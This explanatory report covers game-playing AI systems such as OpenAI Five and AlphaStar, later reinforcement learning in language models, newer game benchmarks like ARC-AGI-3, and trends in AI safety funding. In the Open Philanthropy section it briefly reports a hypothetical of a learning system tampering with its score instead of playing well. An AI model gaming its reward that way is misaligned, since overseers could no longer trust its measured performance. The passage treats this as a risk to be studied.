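The project also left OpenAI with tools and experienced people. OpenAI also used Rapid, the system that spread Dota training over thousands of machines, to train a robot hand. Fortune (2019) listed the hand and the Dota team together among OpenAI's most impressive and expensive achievements. Christopher Berner, Scott Gray, Christopher Hesse and Sutskever co-wrote both the Dota paper and the 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3. Jakub Pachocki, who trained the first Dota bot, became OpenAI's chief scientist in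 2024. This overlap in staff doesn't establish how much the work on language models drew on lessons from Dota, since Sutskever and others had worked on language long before.

By the end of 2018, OpenAI's leaders were preparing to move on from model-free RL, in which an agent learns what to do without learning to predict how the world will respond. In a December email, Sam Altman, who became chief executive the following year, told Musk that OpenAI planned a final tournament in the unrestricted game and would then "call model-free RL complete". He also reported fast progress on language. The unrestricted match never took place.

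Spending on computation kept growing long after OpenAI left Dota. Brockman testified in 2026 that computation had cost OpenAI about $30 million in 2017 and would cost about $50 billion that year, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). The later figure covers serving customers as well as research, so training is only part of it. Still, that one year's spending is five times what Sutskever had thought the hardware for AGI might cost in total.

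### Reinforcement learning in language models

For a few years after 2019, the big increases in computation went into training language models to predict the next word of human text, and RL had a smaller part. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had used PPO to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to give answers that people preferred. This took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built on. Three years earlier, OpenAI Five had used almost 13 times as much RL computation as InstructGPT.

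That changed with models trained to reason at length before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that the accuracy of its o1 model kept improving with more RL. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which was rewarded mainly for correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics. Its accuracy on a demanding American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It learned to write long chains of reasoning and go back to check them without worked examples for the RL stage.

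DeepSeek's algorithm was similar to PPO, which trained OpenAI Five. It keeps PPO's limit on how much a single update can gain from changing the policy, but drops the value function. Instead, the model answers the same question several times, and the average reward is used as the expected reward. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has −0.25, before rescaling.

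This supports OpenAI's view that a fairly simple, known algorithm can achieve far more when given more computation. But language models followed a route closer to AlphaStar's than to OpenAI Five's. They first imitate an enormous amount of human writing, and RL then improves on the imitation, just as AlphaStar began with human games. A model that started from random output would almost never solve a hard problem, so it would almost never receive a reward. The leading language models did not learn to reason through self-play among competing agents, which OpenAI's founders had favoured in 2017. Christiano's question about copying people turned out to be a good one, because copying supplied most of what RL would have been far too slow to find.

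The newer work also gives a clearer picture of diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that a model's success rate on test problems follows an S-shaped curve. The share of the possible improvement that it has achieved after an amount of computation C is

1 / (1 + (M / C)^B)

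where M is the computation needed to get halfway and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, four times the halfway amount achieves 80% of the possible improvement, and sixteen times achieves 94%. Some changes to the training method only made a model reach its ceiling sooner, while others raised the ceiling. A developer who simply adds computation to a poor method therefore gets closer and closer to a disappointing result. The curve let the researchers predict how a run of 100,000 GPU-hours would turn out from its early stages, which nobody could do for OpenAI Five.

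Training on long tasks still takes a lot of computation, for the same reason that Dota 2 did. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, while RL may give it a single reward after many thousands of words. As tasks grow longer, each reward takes more computation to obtain and carries no more information. OpenAI dealt with this in Dota 2 by writing extra rewards for gold, towers and kills by hand. That is harder for open-ended work such as research or running a business, where people often can't agree which intermediate steps deserve a reward.

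## Did game-playing records lose their novelty as tests of AI?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol almost 19 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Few game results in between drew wide notice, although IBM Watson's 2011 win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* did. New records came much faster in the four years after AlphaGo's win.

| Date | System | Game | What was new |
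|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Go | Neural networks judged positions well enough to guide a search that was too large to do by force |
| January 2017 | Libratus (Carnegie Mellon University) | Two-player no-limit poker | A program beat top professionals at a game of hidden cards and bluffing |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | Go | It learned without human games and beat the version that had played Lee |
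| December 2017 | AlphaZero | Go, chess, shogi | One learning method mastered three board games |
| April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Five cooperating agents beat the world champions at a long real-time game |
| July 2019 | Pluribus (Carnegie Mellon and Facebook) | Six-player poker | A program beat professionals when it had several opponents at once |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | An agent reached the top league at a full real-time strategy game |
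| November 2019 | MuZero (DeepMind) | Go, chess, shogi, Atari games | It matched AlphaZero at the board games without being told the rules |

Four of these eight records came within about seven months in 2019, partly because of AlphaGo. Canaan and colleagues write that interest in video games as tests rose sharply after 2016, because AI had mastered the hardest classic board game and researchers needed a harder test.

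Each record also reduced what the next one could show. By 2018 researchers knew that a program could beat professionals at a game with hidden information, and that it could learn a game without human examples. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar showed that learning still worked when a game was long, fast and only partly visible. This was new, but people half expected it. Before AlphaStar appeared, some observers were already betting that a machine would soon win at StarCraft, whereas the Fan Hui result had surprised even AI researchers.

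A rapid series of records could only dull the reaction of people who had noticed the earlier ones, though. MuZero didn't play a famous human, and it was news mainly to specialists. Someone who had heard of AlphaGo and nothing since would have found the Dota 2 result novel.

### Audiences, press and searches

DeepMind's own figure for the Lee match audience is more than 200 million people. It covers five games over a week and presumably includes anyone who watched part of a broadcast. OpenAI reported 100,000 simultaneous livestream viewers for its match of 5 August 2018. The total for the evening could have been several times higher as viewers came and went, but even a million would be 1/200 of the AlphaGo figure. AlphaGo's audience was therefore probably larger, although these numbers can't show by how much.

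AlphaStar's audience is harder to measure. The January 2019 broadcast combined recordings with one live game. The later Grandmaster games were anonymous and had no announced audience, so the broadcast's viewer count leaves out the stronger result.

Google Trends could compare searches for "AlphaGo", "OpenAI Five" and "AlphaStar", since it scores each term against the highest peak in the chosen period. But Google Search is blocked in mainland China, where Go is very popular, so the comparison would probably understate interest in AlphaGo. People curious about the Dota 2 matches may also have searched for "OpenAI" or "Dota bot" instead of "OpenAI Five".

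Canaan and colleagues collected examples of press coverage rather than counting articles, and they warn that the examples are not a representative sample. In their examples, coverage of AlphaGo and its successors dealt with creativity, lost jobs and whether people could control such systems. One article, titled "Why is Elon Musk afraid of AlphaGo-Zero?", described the program as becoming self-aware and discussed what might happen if something like it reached the defence industry. The examples about Dota 2 and StarCraft II mostly concern whether the machines had unfair advantages. This contrast may partly reflect the review's focus on fairness.

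The later games did prompt some questions about danger. Fortune asked about military uses of AlphaStar when DeepMind published the Grandmaster result. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and also worked on AlphaStar, replied that the company's policy was never to help develop military uses, and that StarCraft was too different from real war for any direct application.

AlphaStar was news within the field. The teacher of a university course on AI and games devoted the next class or two to it. In *DeepMind AlphaStar (Starcraft II bot) roundup*, the teacher called it "pretty high-profile breaking news", but added "at least as far as AI & games news goes". This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with a result that many specialists discussed and fewer outsiders heard about.

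Public attention was a poor guide to technical importance long before AlphaGo. TD-Gammon, an IBM program, learned backgammon in 1991 and 1992 with a neural network and self-play. Its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point, and its games changed how experts play some openings. Canaan and colleagues found little discussion of it in the general press at the time. Deep Blue became very famous in 1997, but it relied on special hardware and rules written with chess experts, so TD-Gammon is a much closer ancestor of AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.

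### What makes a game an informative test

A game is an informative test of AI if winning it requires some skill that machines were not known to have. Size alone is not enough. Canaan and colleagues cite an estimate that StarCraft has 10^1685 possible states, compared with 10^170 for Go. But there are 10^3400 ways to choose two 1,700-digit numbers, and people learn little about AI when a computer adds them.

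Go programs had struggled to judge who is ahead. Chess programs did this with formulas that experts wrote, but nobody could write a good enough one for Go. StarCraft II requires several skills at once, including deciding under uncertainty, gathering information and modelling an opponent. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had worked on earlier StarCraft programs but not on AlphaStar, told Fortune that AI software had usually solved such problems one at a time.

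By Klein's standard, AlphaStar should have been at least as informative as AlphaGo. But a win doesn't show that a system has every skill the game calls for, because strength in some can make up for weakness in others. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster despite poor scouting. Mike Cook similarly argued that a Dota 2 system that is excellent in team fights can look better at the whole game than it is.

People also need a clear human standard to know what the machine has surpassed. AlphaGo had the clearest of the three. It beat one of the best players in history at the ordinary game, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. OpenAI Five beat reigning champions, but at a restricted version of the game. AlphaStar was below champion level, and Oriol Vinyals estimated at a press briefing that 50 to 100 people in the world could still beat it. Both later results therefore needed a qualification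 that AlphaGo's didn't, besides the disputes over speed and vision.

A game-playing result matters more widely if the skill transfers to other tasks. People reasonably expect the best human Go player to cope with a larger board, to be able to lose on purpose, and to play passable chess after some practice. Rodney Brooks calls this inferring competence from performance, and the inference fails with machines. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that even AlphaZero could not handle variations of its games without further training. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were just as narrow.

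Some of the methods behind these records worked beyond the original game. AlphaGo Zero's method carried over to chess and shogi within two months, and OpenAI used its Dota 2 training system for a robot hand. Fortune listed weather forecasting, drug research and factory management as possible uses of AlphaStar's techniques. Such claims are hard to assess on the day of a match. Gerald Tesauro, who created TD-Gammon, had warned in the 1990s that the lack of a simulator and scarce data might limit his method in the real world.

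Observers in 2019 were therefore judging two systems with narrower claims to mastery than AlphaGo's, and most of the evidence of transfer had yet to appear. The technical achievement was arguably greater, but outsiders needed to know a lot about StarCraft or Dota 2 to see why.

### How the two projects ended

OpenAI retired its agent from competition in April 2019 and then used Dota 2 only for the public Arena and to finish its research. Sam Altman's email of December 2018, sent before the agent beat the champions, shows that OpenAI already planned to stop.

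After AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, DeepMind's Silver said the lab "may rest at this point". DeepMind returned to StarCraft II in 2023 to introduce AlphaStar Unplugged, a benchmark for learning from recorded human games, not to try to beat the remaining professionals.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the match against Ke Jie, when it had no human rivals left. OpenAI and DeepMind stopped their later projects while people could still beat AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could play only a fraction of Dota 2, so owning the record was probably not their aim. Both companies seem to have decided that they had learned what they wanted about training methods, and that further work would not teach them enough to justify the cost. Stopping then also meant that neither game ever had a decisive match like AlphaGo's in Seoul.

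### Diplomacy and Stratego

Specialised game systems continued to improve after 2019. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises they may break, and then all move at once. To play it well, a machine has to persuade people to cooperate, which no earlier record had required. Meta's Cicero, published in November 2022, combined a language model that wrote messages with a planner that chose moves. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league and finished in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Its average score was more than double that of its human opponents.

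Nine days later DeepMind published DeepNash, which plays Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. DeepNash learned by self-play alone, without searching ahead, and won 42 of 50 ranked games against experts on the largest online Stratego platform.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, between the two announcements. ChatGPT could converse about almost anything, which made a system that could play one game less interesting, even if the game was hard.

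### Language models at the board

Games came back as tests for language models, which had not been built to play them. In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's site for data-science contests, opened Game Arena with a three-day chess tournament among eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2 lost its first match because it repeatedly failed to find a legal move. Kaggle added poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026.

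The chess tournament was worthless as a record, since ordinary chess programs had been far stronger than any human for two decades. It was useful because the models had learned chess only incidentally, from text. A program trained on millions of chess games shows how far training on chess can go. A general model that plays chess badly shows that its fluency in other things did not come with careful planning, and a later version that plays well has gained an ability its developers may not have aimed for.

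The test has also changed in that the opponents are now mostly other models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system for continuously ranking language models across ten games, including board games, games with hidden information and social games. The results of a single tournament become outdated because the models, their instructions and the game software keep changing. Rerunning the tournament is expensive because twenty models make 190 pairs, or 1,900 pairings over ten games, and each pairing needs many matches.

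Lanctot's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength s and sets the chance that player A beats player B at

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A model with strength 3 should thus beat one with strength 1 in 75% of their games. The system estimates the strengths from the results so far and schedules more matches between the pairs whose order is still uncertain. This cut the number of matches by about 62%. The system also balances the different games, so that a quick game that produces thousands of results doesn't decide the whole ranking.

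### ARC-AGI-3

The interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 differ even more from the old contests. François Chollet, who had objected in 2019 that skill at one task is weak evidence of intelligence, devised the ARC-AGI series to measure how well a system learns something new. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Since the system hasn't practised these games, the 45,000 years of play behind OpenAI Five would have helped little. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the model with the median person tested rather than a champion.

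Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low, even for models with impressive results elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the problem to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI changed two settings. One let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other compressed long histories to fit in its memory. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of the same game.

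In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported results for GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

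More reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal without the adapter, but with the adapter the model was close to perfect at all these settings. It also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the situation.

The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models because they all work under the same conditions, but the adapter better shows what GPT-6 Astra can do, since anyone using it for real work would let it remember its own reasoning. AlphaStar's interface had raised a similar problem, except that DeepMind had to take abilities away from it before people accepted the comparison with human players.

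ARC Prize also runs a contest for systems that work offline on limited hardware. On 4 December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a winning score of 72.56%. It also reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% outside the contest, using a provider adapter. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor, using an openly available model that had not been trained on the test games. Its agents tried short series of actions and recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files they could consult later.

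So games remained useful as tests after 2019, but a specially trained system's win over a champion became much less meaningful as one. The new tests also lose their value quickly. The best model had a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after the test's release, and the test might have looked solved even sooner if the model had worked better with the standard harness.

### The League of Legends challenge

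On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk suggested that Grok 5, an upcoming model from his company xAI, should play the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a five-a-side game much like Dota 2, the game OpenAI Five played. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and its reaction time and clicking speed would be limited to human levels. Musk said Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting.

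A win on those terms would answer several of the complaints about OpenAI Five, but "human levels" would still need a definition, as the dispute over AlphaStar's speed had shown. Sheep Esports reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted at once, and that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, offered to discuss it. Nobody had set a date or chosen the players.

The match has not taken place. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but had not done so by 7 December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Its predecessor, Grok 4.8, was also late. It entered reinforcement learning on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), which gives a rewrite of xAI's software as one reason for the delay. On the same day, Musk suggested that Grok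 5 might need another two or three months, which would put its release in early 2027, after the year he had named for the match.

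## Did AI safety investment grow more after AlphaGo than after the later results?

Open Philanthropy, for years the largest donor to AI safety, increased its grants far more in the two years around AlphaGo's win than in the two years around the wins of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. But total spending on AI safety had nearly doubled before the public heard of AlphaGo, and the reasons donors gave for their largest grants had little to do with games.

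### Spending from 2014 to 2017

The earliest yearly totals are the estimates that AI Impacts published in February 2017.

| Year | Spending | Increase in dollars | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | – | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $1.53 million | 87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $3.28 million | 100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | $3.94 million | 60% |

In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Spending rose in 2015 mainly because MIRI expanded and a few researchers in industry took up the subject. DeepMind didn't announce AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui until January 2016, so AlphaGo can't explain that increase.

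Estimated spending grew slightly faster in 2016 than the year before, but the figures are too rough to show that growth really sped up. If spending had grown by 87% again, it would have reached $6.15 million, only $0.41 million below the estimate. For industry, AI Impacts guessed how much time individual researchers spent on safety and assumed that a full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. Miscounting by two full-time researchers would change the total by $0.6 million, which is more than that difference.

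Most of the increase in 2016 came from grants awarded the year before. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and the institute awarded about $7 million in research grants that year. If recipients spent 37% of the grant money in 2016, as AI Impacts assumed, they spent $2.6 million, or about four-fifths of the increase. Everything else, including new staff at DeepMind and OpenAI, added about $0.7 million. Even if AlphaGo caused all of that, it would account for only a tenth of the field's spending in 2016, the year of the Lee match.

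Grants take time to turn into work, so a larger effect could have come in 2017. The forecast of $10.5 million for that year is weak evidence. AI Impacts called it a very loose guess, and it left out the institute's next round of grants and a centre that the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio was planning. It also appeared a month before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a later survey of donors, attributes a figure of about $9 million to the same source, which would mean growth of 37% instead of 60%.

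### Why Open Philanthropy took up AI risk

If AlphaGo moved a lot of money into AI safety, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) is the most likely place to find evidence of it. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, published long explanations of its decisions and announced its interest in AI risk only two months after the Lee Sedol match.

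Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave part of the reasoning in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He listed image recognition, speech recognition, Go, and the spread of deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) to new tasks as areas of recent progress. He thought it "debatable" whether AlphaGo's results should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware DeepMind had used.

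Karnofsky's list left out achievements that impressed the public more than researchers, such as IBM Watson's win at *Jeopardy!*. He included AlphaGo, so he took it seriously as evidence that deep learning could do many things, but it was one example among several.

Karnofsky's estimate of 10% rested more on months of discussion with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the abilities that people have and AI still lacked. The list didn't seem especially long, and no item clearly needed decades of work. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably have focused on AI risk even without the estimate, but would have given it lower priority. AlphaGo could therefore have raised the priority a little by making the estimate more believable.

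In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that the problem was important, that few people worked on it, and that useful work was possible. To illustrate how a reinforcement learning system might go wrong, he used DeepMind's Atari player, which learns from the game score. A more capable system might find a way to tamper with the score instead of playing well. The main text doesn't mention AlphaGo. In the announcement, Karnofsky didn't promise much initial funding because he saw few grants that were ready to make. The investment he described was mostly senior staff time.

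The fullest evidence is *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a personal account by Karnofsky that Open Philanthropy published later in 2016. In 2012 he wrote a long criticism of MIRI. He assumed that if AI experts ignored MIRI's worries, they must have good reasons. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people in the field, he began to suspect that most of them had not thought about the subject.

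The biggest change came with *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of very capable AI by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it drew a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky believed the risk was real by early 2015, after a January conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that experts had no strong hidden counterarguments.

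Karnofsky had once hoped that advanced AI would consist of "tools" that give advice rather than "agents" that pursue goals, but excitement about progress in reinforcement learning made him think that agents might be easier to build. He dates this change to between 2012 and 2015, and says he changed his mind in 2015 about how soon transformative AI might arrive. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a review of the cause by the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, dates from August 2015. Karnofsky doesn't mention AlphaGo in the part of his account that deals with AI risk.

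AlphaGo could have helped indirectly, without people realising it had influenced them. In the months before the May 2016 announcement, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoke to 25. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and said the conversations made him slightly more positive about the cause. They took place around the time of the Lee match, which may have made some of the researchers more receptive, but nobody asked them whether it had. Even if it did, a slight change in Karnofsky's confidence wouldn't have turned a rejected cause into a major priority.

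A September 2016 article, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise presents Open Philanthropy as the latest of several worried donors. It describes their concern alongside a general boom in AI research, and uses self-driving cars as its example of where private money was going.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants fit this history. It gave about $6.6 million for work on AI risk that year, including $5.6 million for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The center was led by Russell, whose agreement with Bostrom had earlier helped persuade Karnofsky.

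### Laboratories and individual researchers

DeepMind's staff knew how strong AlphaGo was before anyone else did. AI Impacts estimated that the company had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016. OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google research group, probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 each. At $300,000 each, four researchers at DeepMind would cost $1.2 million a year, or up to 30% of the increase that AI Impacts forecast for 2017.

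Most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived about nine months after the Lee match, which is compatible with an AlphaGo effect. But DeepMind was growing anyway, and no public document connects these hires to the match. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who joined around then, recalled in the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* that most of the work on AlphaGo happened before his time and that colleagues were now excited about StarCraft. He had already worked on the theory of safe AI, and hiring researchers like him gives a laboratory more safety specialists without adding any to the field.

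AlphaGo unsettled some people. In Slice of MIT's *Grad Life*, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes spending months reading about automation after the win, and says that it "sparked a crisis". The student had taken up engineering to relieve suffering and now wondered whether human work would soon be useless. This worry was more about losing purpose than about losing control of AI, and such worries add to the AI safety workforce only if the people who have them move into the field.

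In at least one clearer case, a mathematician who later worked on AI safety recalled getting the impression from AlphaGo that a system that perceives a situation well needs only a little reasoning on top. This idea led the mathematician to take deep learning seriously, and to move into safety years later. If others took the same route, AlphaGo brought people into the field in the 2020s, too late to appear in any count for 2016 or 2017. The later results could have had equally slow effects.

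### Open Philanthropy's grants from 2015 to 2020

No organisation published comparable totals for the whole field after 2017, so the best yearly series is Open Philanthropy's record of its grants for reducing AI risk. Two grants are much larger than the rest: the $30 million for OpenAI in March 2017, and $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The last column of the table spreads the OpenAI grant evenly over the three years it covered and the CSET grant over five.

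| Year | All AI risk grants | Without the OpenAI and CSET grants | With those two grants spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | $6.6 million | $6.6 million |
| 2017 | $43 million | $13 million | $23 million |
| 2018 | About $7 million | About $7 million | About $17 million |
| 2019 | About $63 million | About $8 million | About $29 million |
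| 2020 | About $14 million | About $14 million | About $25 million |

The figures for 2018 to 2020 are reconstructed from a published trend line. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis from 2022, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars, with a slope of $9.34 million a year and a correlation of 0.65. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2030 imply that the seven totals average about $31 million. Open Philanthropy gave about $82 million in 2021. Given that figure and the totals for 2015 to 2017, only one set of positive values for the three missing years fits the average, the slope and the correlation. The value for 2018 is the least certain, because rounding in the forecasts allows anything from $4 million to $10 million.

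AlphaGo beat Lee early in 2016, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had their best-known wins in 2019, so a fair comparison is between the change from 2015 to 2017 and the change from 2018 to 2020. Without the two largest grants, Open Philanthropy's giving rose by about $12 million in the first period and $7 million in the second. With the two grants spread out, it rose by about $22 million and $8 million. Giving grew more around AlphaGo on both measures, in dollars and in percentages.

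Much of this difference comes from the age of the programme. By the end of 2015, Open Philanthropy had made only one grant in this category, $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's research programme. Once it made AI risk a priority, its giving was almost certain to grow many times over. In early 2018, before OpenAI announced OpenAI Five, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it might be several years or more before Open Philanthropy tried to raise its total giving much above the existing level of over $100 million a year for all causes.

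Karnofsky put the 2017 total for AI risk at about $40 million, slightly less than the sum of the individual grants. Another $6.5 million of it went to technical research at MIRI, Berkeley and Stanford. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, after a grant of $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy had kept the earlier grant small because it had doubts about MIRI's research, found the quality of that research hard to judge, and didn't want to appear to endorse MIRI while Open Philanthropy itself had little experience in the area. The annual amount rose from $0.5 million to $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy gave more because it was becoming more confident in MIRI and in its own judgement, and a game-playing result would not have increased that confidence.

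The OpenAI grant came a year after the Lee match and five months before OpenAI's bot beat Dendi at Dota 2. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to be a partnership that would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

Much of the $30 million grant may not count as safety investment. AI Impacts counted only the part of a laboratory's budget spent on safety. At the end of 2016, OpenAI's safety spending covered at most one and a half researchers, or $450,000 a year, while the grant provided $10 million a year. OpenAI's safety team grew afterwards, but most of the grant could still have supported ordinary AI research. The grant accounts for $10 million of the $22 million increase in the spread-out figures from 2015 to 2017.

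### When did the CSET grant happen?

Open Philanthropy announced the CSET grant in early 2019 but counted it in its review of 2018. The table above counts it in 2019, the year of AlphaStar and the match against OG, and shows total grants rising ninefold that year. If the grant is counted in 2018 instead, the total is about $62 million for 2018 and $8 million for 2019, a fall of 87%. Depending on the year chosen for this one grant, the totals could be used to argue that the later games frightened donors or that donors lost interest.

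The review suggests that Open Philanthropy decided on the grant before DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins on 24 January 2019, and well before the OG match in April, so neither event is likely to have prompted it. The 2018 Dota 2 matches came early enough to have influenced the decision, but Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a different purpose for the grant. It presents CSET as a source of better training and advice for governments and companies on matters such as technological competition between great powers.

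Smaller annual programmes are less sensitive to dates. Open Philanthropy gave $2,325,000 to the 2019 class of its AI doctoral fellowship and $2,300,000 to the 2020 class. This is only one programme, but it didn't expand in the year after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster.

Open Philanthropy also filed some relevant funding outside its AI category. Its general support for the Future of Life Institute, $626,000 between 2017 and 2020, is listed under global catastrophic risks. The institute works on AI among other dangers, so the exact share of the money that belongs in the table is unknown.

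### Estimates for the whole field in 2019 and 2020

The careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grant records to estimate that donors and organisations in the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports this estimate, which is almost four times AI Impacts' forecast for 2017.

Taken at face value, the two sources contradict the claim that growth slowed after AlphaGo. Spending rose from $1.75 million to $6.56 million between 2014 and 2016, an average of

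(6.56 / 1.75)^(1/2) − 1 = 94% a year

From $10.5 million in 2017 to $40 million in 2019, the average is

(40 / 10.5)^(1/2) − 1 = 95% a year

The close match is a coincidence. The forecast for 2017 was probably too low because it was made before that year's largest grants, which would exaggerate later growth. The two sources also count different things. AI Impacts included safety researchers at companies, while a total based on grant records can depend heavily on how one counts a payment meant to last five years.

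The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risk from AI. Compared with $40 million for 2019, that could be anything from a 75% fall to a 25% rise.

All these figures probably miss some of the growth after 2017. The *Overview* leaves company spending, smaller funds, academic grants and individual gifts out of its yearly chart. If DeepMind and OpenAI responded to their own systems by hiring more safety researchers, a count of donations would not include that spending. Some donations also rose for reasons unrelated to AI. *Timeline of AI safety* notes that people who had become rich through cryptocurrency gave money to MIRI in 2017, when cryptocurrency prices rose sharply. That increase came a year after the Lee match, so it is hard to separate from any response to AlphaGo.

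### New organisations and staff

Counts of new organisations seem at first to support the historical claim more strongly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by Stephen McAleese, lists AI safety organisations with their founding dates, which the counts below use unchanged. It separates technical research groups from those working on policy, forecasting, advocacy and similar matters.

| Year | Technical groups | Other groups |
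|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 5 | 2 |
| 2017 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |

Five technical groups were founded in 2016, AlphaGo's year, and none in 2019. Foundings of other groups rose from four in 2016 and 2017 to seven in 2018 and 2019. The two lists together contain ten foundings in the first two years and nine in the next two, with OpenAI appearing in both lists for 2016. The steep drop in technical foundings after 2016 disappears when policy groups are included.

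The technical peak of 2016 is also largely an error:

- OpenAI launched in December 2015, before AlphaGo was public. *Timeline of AI safety* puts it in the right year.
- Jacob Steinhardt was still a student in 2016, one of the three junior researchers advising Karnofsky. Steinhardt started a research group at Berkeley in 2019.
- David Krueger was a doctoral student in Montreal and became a lecturer at Cambridge only in 2021.
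- Owain Evans worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and set up Truthful AI years later.

That leaves the Center for Human-Compatible AI as the only one of the five that began in 2016. The *Timeline* also dates one of the two policy groups listed for 2016, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, to 2015. McAleese's list dates Open Philanthropy to 2017, when it became legally separate from GiveWell, but it had already been making grants for years.

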